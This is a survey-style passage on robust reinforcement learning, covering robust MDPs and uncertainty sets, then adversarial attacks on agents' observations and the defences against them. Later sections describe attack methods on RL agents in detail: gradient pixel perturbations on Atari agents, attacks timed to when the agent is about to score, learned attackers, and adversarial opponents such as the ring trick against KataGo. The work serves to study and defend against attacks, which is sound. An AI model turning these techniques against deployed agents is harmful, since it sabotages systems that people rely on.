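Near the upright position a pendulum is almost linear, and H-infinity theory gives the best controller exactly. Morimoto and Doya's learned actor and disturber came close to this solution. In a harder task, their controller had to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. It still succeeded when they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, whereas a standard RL controller failed. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings. They tested only one altered pendulum, in simulation, and did not compare the learned disturber with random pushes. Pinto and colleagues later also used an adversary that applies forces.

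### The robust Bellman equation

Robust methods in operations research guarded against worst-case transition probabilities instead of worst-case forces. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider's *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (2001) showed that finding the best policy for the worst model is NP-hard in general but tractable when the uncertainty set is convex. It also linked the problem to H-infinity control. Two reports from 2002 then developed the theory separately, one by Iyengar and the other, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

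Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of possible distributions over next states after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward and γ is again the discount rate. It differs from the ordinary equation only in the inner minimum.

In the can-collecting robot example, the chance β that the robot survives a search on a low battery lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Its cautious policy has values of 16.9 from a high battery and 15.3 from a low one. A search on a low battery is worth 2 + 0.9 × 15.3 = 15.7 if the battery lasts and −3 + 0.9 × 16.9 = 12.3 if it runs out. Nature sets β = 0.5 to make the worse outcome as likely as possible, so searching is worth 14.0. Waiting is worth 14.7 and recharging 15.3, so the robot recharges. If β were fixed at 0.9, searching would be worth 15.4 and the robot would search instead.

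To solve the equation, one can start from any guess for V, apply the right-hand side to every state, and repeat. Iyengar proves that each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, as in an ordinary MDP. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, each round also requires computing the inner minimum. If the uncertainty set limits the KL divergence from an estimated distribution, this reduces to a search over one number, and Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests on random problems, however, robust value iteration took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states (8.8 seconds against 4.7) and almost five times as long with 2,000 states, though he had not optimised the code.

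### How large a set to allow

Both teams used statistics to choose the size of their uncertainty sets. Suppose a designer has n observations of the next state after action a in state s, and there are m possible next states. For large n, 2n times the KL divergence between the true and estimated distributions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With three possible next states and 100 observations, a set with a 95% chance of containing the true distribution has a radius of 5.99/200, or about 0.03. With 10,000 observations, the radius is about 0.0003.

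Such a set covers sampling error when the environment stays the same. It offers little protection against later change, and even less as more data shrink the set. If the robot's battery ages after the records end, a set built from 10,000 old observations will be too narrow to cover much of the effect. A designer who wants to cover such change must use judgement to decide how far to widen the set, just as someone must choose ε in adversarial training.

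Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems in which the decision-maker must choose when to stop a process and collect a reward. At the 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. The loss was probably small because the two policies differed in only a few states. The large gain was partly due to the test's design, since the worst case came from the same set of probabilities used to compute the robust policy.

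### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if nature can choose the distribution for each state and action separately, with no choice restricting any other. The worst case over the whole future is then the worst next step followed by the worst continuation, so the recursion can handle one step at a time. If nature's choice now limited its later choices, the minimum at one state would depend on what nature had done elsewhere.

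This freedom can produce a worst case that could never happen. Suppose an agent bets on heads and then on tails with a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Under a rectangular uncertainty set, the worst case is a chance of 0.4 for the first bet and 0.6 for the second, so the agent expects 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 wins. If both bets use the same coin, with chance p of heads, the expected number of wins is p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p. A planner that assumes rectangularity would therefore accept a guaranteed 0.9 wins instead of playing, even though playing yields more wins on average.

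Iyengar gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet that the ball is not red wins with probability 2/3 whatever the urn contains. Suppose that between 9 and 45 balls are blue. A rectangular nature can use an urn with 45 blue balls for the announcement and one with 9 for the final colour, which gives

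15/90 + (75/90) × (9/39) ≈ 0.36

The bet has no uncertainty about its odds at all, but the planner's worst case is barely half the true probability.

The friction of the floor under a robot is a single number that affects many states at once. A rectangular uncertainty set lets friction vary independently between states, so the worst case can be a floor that is slippery whenever the robot pushes off and sticky whenever it needs to slide. No real floor does this, so a policy that is best for that worst case may be needlessly cautious on every real floor.

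A weaker version, s-rectangularity, makes nature choose the distributions for all actions in a state together. Suppose the agent bets on a single coin toss and may pick either side. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, nature picks a different coin for each bet, and the agent can guarantee only a 0.4 chance of winning. Under s-rectangularity, nature must use the same coin for both bets, so an agent that picks a side at random with equal probability wins half the time, whatever the coin's bias. The best robust policy may therefore be random, whereas (s, a)-rectangular problems always have a deterministic optimal policy.

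### When nature can change its mind

Under rectangularity, nature can also choose the transition probabilities again each time the agent returns to the same state and action. Iyengar considers this reasonable for a traffic network, where conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction. In a data network, packets return much sooner, so the unknown delays are likely to be unchanged.

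Nilim and El Ghaoui derived their uncertainty sets by assuming that the transition probabilities are fixed. They said they let nature change the probabilities over time because the game with fixed probabilities seemed hard to solve, and the worst case with changing probabilities is at least as bad.

If the agent commits to a stationary policy, which always treats a state the same way, the two games give it the same worst-case value in the discounted infinite-horizon setting. Iyengar finds this reassuring, but the result covers only repeated visits to a state, not cases where one coin or one floor affects several states. A stationary policy also gives up the chance to learn. With a fixed coin, an agent could estimate p from the first hundred tosses and bet accordingly. Against a nature that chooses afresh each time, past tosses don't help predict the next one, so the theory gives the agent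 no reason to adapt.

Several remedies restrict nature without specifying its choices completely. One that Moos and colleagues describe, under the name "lightning does not strike twice", limits the number of states or steps at which nature may depart from the estimated model. Applied to the two bets, with a fair coin as the estimate, the limit gives an intermediate worst case:

| What nature may choose | Worst-case expected wins |
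|---|---|
| A separate coin for each bet | 0.8 |
| A biased coin for one bet only | 0.9 |
| One coin for both bets | 1.0 |

In experiments, this approach did better than both fully robust and ordinary policies. Another remedy, by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor, maximises a weighted sum of the return under the estimated model and the worst-case return. They solved this problem for uncertain rewards but showed that it may be intractable when the transitions are uncertain.

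A designer can also use knowledge of what is likely to change. In *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) argue that sets based on a distance alone may be much larger than the set of environments an agent will meet. In their example, doctors prescribe drugs by age, and patients at a new hospital may differ in age, but a drug's effect at a given age stays the same. Singh and colleagues therefore let the adversary change only the age distribution, and only by a limited amount. They use this approach to train classifiers and to evaluate treatment policies from existing records. Its protection depends on the designer being right about which variables can shift.

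### People who worked on both sides

Ideas passed between the two fields partly because some people worked in both. J. Andrew Bagnell worked on uncertain MDPs, then wrote a thesis on policies that are robust to inaccurate models, *Learning Decisions* (Bagnell, 2004), and later turned to supervised DRO and imitation learning. Laurent El Ghaoui moved in the same direction over a longer period, from robust MDPs to co-authoring TRADES, a 2019 method for training image classifiers.

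Xu and Mannor studied both uncertain MDPs and the robustness of support vector machines, a family of classifiers. They also proved that supervised learning algorithms that are robust to noise generalise well. Moos and colleagues report a belief that something similar holds in reinforcement learning, but add that it is unclear how the proof would carry over. The same difficulty applies to much of what passed between the fields, because researchers can easily restate a minimax objective for a new setting but need new evidence that it helps there.

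Control theory and operations research supplied methods for handling altered dynamics, where forces or transition probabilities change. The small pixel perturbations that researchers used to attack Atari agents came from work on image classifiers.

### A Wasserstein adversary for cart-pole

The paper by Sinha and colleagues, mainly about image classifiers, ends with a direct test of the transfer. They trained an agent by Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state from experience. The task was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. After each simulated step to a state ŝ, the adversary replaced ŝ with the state s that minimised

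r(s) + γ max_a Q(s, a) + λc(s, ŝ)

where c is the cost of moving the state and λ its price. The agent then learned from s as if the simulator had produced it.

In the experiment, Sinha and colleagues left out the middle term, so the adversary lowered only the immediate reward. Because that reward depended only on the pole's angle, the adversary just tilted the pole a little further from the vertical. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and measured how many steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 400.

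| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |
| Lighter pole, longer pole or weaker gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |

These are large gains under changes that the adversary never made explicitly, with no loss of performance in the original environment. They support the idea that a bounded adversary can prepare an agent for unfamiliar dynamics. However, the perturbation was well suited to the test, because the three harder environments are all less stable than the original, and an adversary that keeps tilting the pole gives the agent practice with similar instability.

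The robust agent was compared only with an agent trained without perturbations, so random tilts might have helped as much. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may have helped by making the agent explore more, since it also learned faster in the original environment.

### The price of learning from samples

Robust dynamic programming assumes the uncertainty set is known. An RL agent has to estimate the centre of that set from experience, and robustness can increase the amount of experience it needs. Most theory avoids part of this difficulty by assuming either a simulator that produces any transition on request or a large dataset that covers the relevant states. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) drop both assumptions in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*. Their agent interacts with a single training environment and has to learn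 a policy that performs well in the worst nearby environment.

Let the environment have S states and A actions, with H steps in each episode. The agent should come within ε of the best worst-case return. For an uncertainty set based on the chi-squared divergence (the Pearson divergence of supervised DRO) with radius σ, the algorithm needs a number of steps of the order of

H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Raising σ from 0 to 1 therefore doubles the bound. The paper also gives a lower bound of the same form, which would make the algorithm close to optimal. But at σ = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP, for which the regret bound that the paper cites implies about H⁴SA/ε² steps. The lower bound cannot hold all the way down to zero, so the extra factor of H is not a reliable measure of the price of a small amount of robustness.

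With the KL divergence, both bounds also grow in inverse proportion to the smallest positive transition probability under the optimal robust policy. Rare events matter more because nature can make them much more common. With a radius of 0.1, for example, it can raise an event's probability from 0.1% to about 3.7%. The agent must learn what follows such an event, but sees one only about once in a thousand attempts during training. The upper bound also has a factor of exp(2H²), which exceeds 10⁸⁶ for episodes of just ten steps. The lower bound has no such factor, so that factor may reflect a weakness of the proof or the algorithm more than the difficulty of the problem.

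Some uncertainty sets include transitions to states that the agent never reaches in training. Sets defined by total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, can do this. A cleaning robot that never meets stairs in training might have to plan for a 5% chance of reaching them, with no data on what to do there. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the information deficit. Earlier work on online learning often avoided it with assumptions that make the worst outcomes predictable, such as the existence of states in which the agent has already failed.

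All these bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for an agent that sees camera images. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025), a second paper by the same team, replaces the table of values with a general class of functions, such as neural networks. The new bound depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which measures how complex the errors in the agent's worst-case value estimates can be. It does not depend on the number of states or actions.

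The guarantee still requires every transition that nature may use to be possible in the training environment. Without this condition, according to the paper, the amount of experience needed can grow exponentially. The theory therefore covers changes in the probabilities of transitions that were possible in training, but not transitions that were impossible there, such as those on a staircase if the training environment had none.

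## Attacks on what a policy observes, and training against them

Whereas the adversary in a robust MDP changes how the world responds to the agent, an attack on observations changes only what the agent perceives. In a game of Pong, for example, the ball stays on course but the agent receives a slightly altered image of the screen. Researchers took this idea directly from image classification, since an agent that plays from the screen picks an action much as a classifier picks a label.

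### Fast gradient attacks on Atari agents

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three RL algorithms to play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One algorithm, DQN, estimates the value of each action and always takes the best one, while the other two, TRPO and A3C, learn a probability for each action. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the scores over ten games. The agents saw the last four frames as 84 × 84 greyscale images, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1.

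The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) almost failed on DQN because of a masked gradient. A DQN agent always takes its top-rated action, and a tiny change to the image usually leaves that action the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues solved this by converting the value estimates into probabilities only to compute the attack, while the agent still played by taking its top-rated action. DQN agents were more vulnerable to the attack than the other agents tested.

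In many cases, an attack with ε = 0.001 reduced the agent's score by at least half. That ε is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding the attacked image to 256 levels would restore the original. An attacker would therefore have to alter the pixel values inside the agent's software, after the camera or game had produced the image.

Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. Four frames contain 28,224 pixel values, so at ε = 0.001 the total change allowed is about 28, enough to turn 28 of them from black to white. These attacks did the most damage. In Pong, one drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Attacks computed against one agent also worked on others, though less well. In most games, they still lowered scores considerably when the two agents had learned by different algorithms.

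An attacker can also choose when to perturb an agent's observations. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an A3C agent playing Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per game, did little harm. They then perturbed a frame only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, which usually meant it was about to score. This took about 120 perturbations per game and was very effective. Timing doesn't matter in this way in image classification, because an error on one image doesn't affect the next.

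### Early adversarial training

Kos and Song also retrained their agent on perturbed frames. It became resistant to FGSM, even when the perturbations were larger or smaller than those it had trained on. Retraining with strong enough random noise helped too, though perhaps less. These were preliminary results on one game, and FGSM was the only attack they tested. That is a weak test, because image classifiers trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to attacks with several steps. When Kos and Song mapped the actions the agent would choose for images close to a given frame, the map looked even more fragmented after retraining than before.

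Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, perturbed each observation with a certain probability during training. Zhang and colleagues report that in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, this raised a DQN agent's score under attack from −21 to −5.

These attacks made the agent's preferred action less likely, which may only lead it to choose the second-best action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to make the agent choose the worst action, the one with the lowest estimated value Q(s, a). Their attack finds a direction of change in the observation that makes this action more likely and tries steps of several lengths. It then keeps the altered observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state. On two simple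 control tasks, it harmed the agent's performance more than Huang and colleagues' attack did.

Pattanaik and colleagues then retrained agents under this attack, but they tested the retrained agents mainly on changes to the simulated physics. *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (Mandlekar and colleagues, 2017), a concurrent paper, also tested its agents mainly on such changes. Its adversary targeted the size of the agent's control signal rather than the resulting harm. Pattanaik and colleagues criticised that paper for comparing the best of several trained agents instead of their average. Neither paper established whether the retrained agents could resist a strong attack on their observations.

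In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training did not make RL agents robust to attacks on their observations. On Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward, an agent trained normally with PPO, a common RL algorithm, scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. With adversarial training on half of the steps, the scores were 174 and 42. However, the comparison put adversarial training at a disadvantage. PPO does not learn Q(s, a), so the training attack used observations to which the agent assigned a low value, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such observations need not lead to bad actions.

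A later comparison with better-trained agents was less extreme but still discouraging. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a Hopper agent trained with the method of Pattanaik and colleagues scored 2,755 without an attack and 291 under the strongest attack, compared with 636 for an ordinarily trained agent under the strongest attack. Across four robot tasks, adversarial training raised the worst score on two and lowered it on the other two, relative to ordinary training.

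### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues blamed these failures partly on the lack of a theory, and in 2020 they proposed the state-adversarial MDP. It adds one element to an ordinary MDP, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show when the true state is s. For a noisy position sensor, B(s) might contain every position within a metre of the true one. At each step:

1. The adversary sees the true state s and picks an observation ŝ from B(s).
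2. The agent sees only ŝ and draws an action from π(·|ŝ).
3. The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state s.

For a fixed policy, we can compute the worst case by the same kind of recursion as in a robust MDP:

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Finding the best policy is harder, and there may be no policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example of three states, 1, 2 and 3, arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It gets a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The discount rate is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time.

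| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3, no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, with the adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random with equal chances | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The policy that is best without an adversary earns nothing with one, because the adversary shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The adversary can't affect a policy that chooses at random or one that always stays, because neither depends on the observation. Always staying earns the maximum from states 2 and 3, and any policy that matches this maximum must stay whatever it is shown, since otherwise the adversary could make it leave. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where choosing at random earns 50. So no policy is best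 from all three states.

The proof covers only policies that choose actions from the current observation alone. An agent that can remember its rewards does much better here. It can start by staying once. If it earns a reward, it is in state 2 or 3 and should keep staying. If it earns nothing, it is in state 1 and should move on once and then stay. This strategy earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and 99 from state 1, and the adversary can't affect it.

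### Penalising changes in the action

Since an optimal policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues limited the damage instead. Their bound on the loss of return grows with the largest change that an attack can make to the action probabilities, so their method adds a penalty for this change to the usual RL loss:

min_θ L_RL(θ) + κ Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D(π_θ(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|ŝ))

The sum runs over states that the agent visits in training, D measures how much two action distributions differ, and κ sets the penalty's strength. In robot tasks, a policy typically outputs an average action μ(s) and adds random noise of variance σ². If D is the KL divergence, the penalty for one state is then the largest value of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖²/(2σ²) over allowed observations ŝ. For DQN, the penalty applies when some allowed observation would make another action's value higher than, or too close to, that of the action the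 agent prefers.

The inner maximisation can't start with a plain gradient step from the true observation, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either added noise to the search or computed bounds on how far the network's outputs could move for any observation in B(s). With the bounds, training reduces an upper limit on the penalty, and the designer can sometimes certify that no allowed perturbation would change an action.

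The penalty closely resembles the stability term in TRADES. Like that term, it needs no labels, and it is zero for a policy that always takes the same action. In Hopper, the highest setting of κ lowered the score to 1,436 when there was no attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games against a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 1/255. The version in the table uses the bounds.

| Game | Ordinary DQN, no attack / attack | Adversarial training, no attack / attack | With the penalty, no attack / attack | Actions certified |
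|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |

In Pong, the certificates covered every action in the test games, so no perturbation within the budget could have changed the scores. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, the attack didn't lower the score either, but the certificates covered only 47.5% of actions. There is no general way to certify the return itself, because the effect of a changed action depends on the game.

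The penalty sometimes improved scores even without an attack. On Humanoid, a walking task in which the agent observes 376 numbers, the score rose from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty can help on tasks where training is difficult.

### Why the worst sequence needs planning

Most of these attacks choose each perturbation separately, which can miss the worst sequence. Suppose that a delivery robot can take a paved road, a muddy road or a cliff path. Compared with the paved road, the muddy road lowers its score by 3 points and the cliff path by only 1, because an undisturbed robot walks along the cliff safely. An attacker who aims for the worst action at each step sends the robot into the mud, where it loses 3 points. If the attacker plans ahead, it sends the robot along the cliff, then alters one more observation so that the robot steps off and loses 100.

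Accurate value estimates don't solve this problem if they are for an undisturbed agent. The cliff path is nearly as good as the paved road if nobody interferes again, so its estimated value is nearly as high.

An attacker can learn to plan its attacks by reinforcement learning. If the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and its environment together form an ordinary MDP for the attacker. The attacker's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues trained such attackers in 2021 and found them stronger than all the earlier attacks they tried. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack nearly stopped the robot, while the learned attacker made it walk backwards, for a score of −872.

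The 2021 paper also shows that a policy can be vulnerable even when it doesn't use a neural network. In a small grid with a goal and several traps, the agent followed an exact table of the best action in each cell. An attacker that could shift the observed position by one cell still made it hit a trap repeatedly. Penalising abrupt changes in a network's output therefore cannot fully repair a policy that is unsafe when its observations are slightly wrong.

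The remedy in the paper is to train the agent against a learned attacker, a method called ATLA:

1. Keep the agent fixed and train the attacker to lower the agent's reward.
2. Keep the attacker fixed and train the agent on the altered observations.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

Against a fixed attacker, earlier observations help the agent work out the true state, so the team also gave the agent a network with memory. In the grid, a policy with only eight memory states nearly eliminated the attacker's effect. Memory alone was not enough on robot tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the worst score was −660 for an ordinary agent and −886 for one with memory. It rose to 2,485 with memory and ATLA, and to 4,806 when the team also added the 2020 penalty.

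### Stronger attackers

An attacker that must choose a whole image has thousands of pixel values to set, which makes learning slow. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the task between a learned "director," which chooses the action the agent should be tricked into taking, and a gradient-based search, which finds a perturbation that causes it. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director's problem is far smaller. The resulting attack, PA-AD, lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score in Pong from 21 to −21 with ε = 0.0002, a twentieth of one brightness level. The attack of Huang and colleagues lowered it to −10, and the earlier learned attacker of 2021, given the same number of training steps, lowered it only to 20.

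The table gives scores on Ant from the same paper, with weaker attacks at the top. The penalty column shows the 2020 method. The ATLA agent also has memory and the penalty, and the PA-ATLA agent trained against PA-AD.

| Attack on Ant | Ordinary | Penalty | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,359 | 5,469 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 | 5,366 | 5,496 |
| Largest change in action at each step | 1,759 | 4,662 | 5,240 | 5,328 |
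| Robust Sarsa (lowest estimated value at each step) | 268 | 3,412 | 4,136 | 4,124 |
| Learned attacker of 2021 | −872 | 2,511 | 3,765 | 3,694 |
| PA-AD | −2,580 | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 |

The agent with the penalty looked fairly robust against the attacks known in 2020, but PA-AD made it walk backwards with the same budget. The PA-ATLA agent performed much better under attack, but it had trained against the same kind of attack that produced its lowest score, so a new kind might lower that score further.

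### 2,328 attackers for each agent

Learned attackers are RL agents, so their strength depends on settings such as the learning rate. An agent may look robust only because its attacker was poorly tuned. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six defences and attacked each with PA-AD under 432 combinations of settings. The strongest 5% of combinations overlapped little from one defence to another.

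They therefore tested every agent against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 of the PA-AD type, 600 like those from 2021 and 432 of the Robust Sarsa type. Earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. Testing six methods took about 8,300 processor hours per task.

| Training method | HalfCheetah, no attack / worst | Hopper, no attack / worst | Walker2d, no attack / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2020 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
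| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL (learns worst-case values) | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis (method of Andam and colleagues) | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Sun and colleagues had reported worst scores for PA-ATLA of 3,840 on HalfCheetah, 1,529 on Hopper and 2,248 on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. The new figures are lower on all three, but the attackers may not account for the whole difference, because the newer study also used a different version of the simulator and trained each method without the 2020 penalty.

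Much the same happened with image classifiers, where Athalye and colleagues broke defences that had passed weaker tests. One of their checks was that a stronger attack should succeed more often than a weaker one. The PA-ATLA agent fails this check on Walker2d, where Robust Sarsa, an attack from 2020, cut its reward to 1,624 and PA-AD cut it only to 3,736. In theory PA-AD can find the worst attack, so its training must have got stuck before reaching it. For classifiers, researchers responded with AutoAttack, a small, fixed set of attacks with no settings to tune. The results of Andam and colleagues suggest that no equally small, fixed set of learned attackers would be enough for RL agents.

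An average score over attackers can also mislead, because it can hide disastrous failures against a few of them. In one comparison, the agent with the best average had such failures, while another agent had none. Andam and colleagues therefore also report the average score against the worst few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis scored better than the 2020 penalty when this average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when it covered more.

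Advis itself estimates the worst-case return without running an attacker. Importance weighting, which corrects for covariate shift in supervised learning, serves here to predict how an attacked agent would do from records of an undisturbed one. The method works as follows:

1. Record runs of the undisturbed agent during normal training.
2. Compute bounds on the network's outputs over all observations within the budget.
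3. For each recorded action that turned out better than expected, find the lowest probability that the bounds allow. For every other action, find the highest.
4. Divide each of these by the action's original probability, and multiply the ratios over successive steps to get a weight for the run.
5. Estimate the worst-case return as the weighted average of the recorded returns, and train the agent to raise it or to bring it closer to the ordinary return.

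Because the ratios multiply, the estimate includes the effect of perturbations that build up over many steps, but it is also unstable. If every action in a 100-step run becomes 20% more likely, the run gets a weight of about 80 million, and if every action becomes 20% less likely, the weight is close to zero. Andam and colleagues reduce this instability by using short stretches of each run, rescaling the weights and raising ε gradually during training. The estimate is still approximate, because there may be no single altered observation that produces all the probabilities from step 3. With similar batch sizes, Advis took about 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, while PA-ATLA took almost four times as long.

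Advis had the best worst-case score on all three tasks, but its designers ran the comparison, and a new attack could still lower its scores. Without an attack, it had the lowest score of the five methods in the table on both Hopper and Walker2d.

### Noise, brightness and rotation

These tests measure success against an adversary. If the aim is reliability, how the agents cope with changes that nobody optimised to make them fail matters more. Random sensor noise is the mildest such test because it stays within the budget that the agents trained for. The scores below, from Sun and colleagues, are for random noise of that size.

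| Task | Ordinary | Penalty | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 | 2,710 | 3,165 | 3,325 |
| Walker2d | 3,007 | 4,867 | 3,927 | 4,129 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,486 | 3,619 | 6,164 | 6,215 |
| Ant | 5,261 | 4,986 | 5,366 | 5,496 |

Training against a learned attacker gave higher scores than ordinary training on all four tasks, including HalfCheetah, where the ordinary agent did better without noise. In these tests, this training evidently prepared agents for ordinary sensor errors, though the scores varied a lot between runs and the ATLA agent's memory may account for some of its gain. The penalty alone helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained with random noise, which might have done just as well.

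The results are worse for changes outside the budget. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, Korkmaz compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues. She changed the brightness and contrast of the screen, rotated it slightly or added compression artefacts. Some of these changes were too small for a person to notice. The ordinary agents generally withstood the changes better than the robustly trained agents.

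Korkmaz measured the drop in score as a fraction of the gap between the agent's normal score and the lowest possible score. A larger drop on this scale doesn't always mean a lower score under perturbation, because the two kinds of agent may have different normal scores. In Pong it does mean a lower score, because both kinds play perfectly without perturbations.

The penalty might not help here because it keeps the action stable when each pixel changes by at most 1/255, but a slight rotation can move the edge of an object by a whole pixel and turn that pixel from black to white, a change 255 times as large. This doesn't explain why the robust agents did worse than ordinary ones. Perhaps the robust agents relied more on large features of the image that the attack could barely change, as some adversarially trained classifiers rely on backgrounds, but the experiments did not test this.

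A fuller study, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), reached the same conclusion and found that damaging changes are common enough to find without access to the agent's network. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) reports that adversarially trained policies share weaknesses that outsiders can exploit, and proposes detecting attacks instead. Most of this evidence comes from one researcher and from Atari games, but it agrees with findings on image classifiers, where robustness to small perturbations also carried over poorly to most natural shifts.

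### Opponents that behave oddly

An attacker may not need to alter an agent's observations directly if it can act in the same world. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed agents in games between simulated humanoid robots. The agents had learned by playing against copies of themselves, but this did not prepare them for the adversarial opponents. In one game, where the agent has to run past an opponent that tries to block it, a normal opponent won 47% of the time. The adversarial opponent won 86% of the time without ever standing up, by falling to the ground and moving its limbs in ways that made the runner lose its balance.

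Every observation in these games was accurate, and the opponent's movements were all physically possible but unlike anything the agent had met in training. Agents that could not see the opponent's position did better against the adversary than agents that could. Further training against a particular adversary protected an agent from it, but Gleave and colleagues could then train a new adversary that beat the retrained agent, this time by tripping it up.

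The same kind of attack works on Go programs that play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, at superhuman settings. The adversary won with a trick rather than by playing Go well. It got KataGo to surround some of the adversary's stones with a large ring, then captured the ring, which KataGo had not treated as being in danger. Strong human players could learn the trick and use it without a computer.

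Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The first trained KataGo on hand-constructed positions that showed the attack. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, much as ATLA does. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

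Go should be a favourable case for a defender because the rules never change, the opponent can make only legal moves, and the programs are extremely strong in ordinary play. Most of the reliable new attacks, like the earlier ones, relied on ring-shaped groups of stones. Training had taught the programs to handle particular versions of this attack but not to recognise it in general.

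## Training policies against altered dynamics and environments

A robot trained in simulation encounters different friction, different masses and weaker motors in the real world. Attacks on observations do not change these properties, so a designer has to alter the simulated dynamics during training to prepare a policy for them. Researchers have tried both random variation and adversaries.

### Random settings and the worst fraction of them

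Domain randomisation draws new simulator settings ξ for every episode, such as masses and friction coefficients, and trains one policy to do well on average:

max_π E_{ξ∼D} E_{π,P_ξ} [G]

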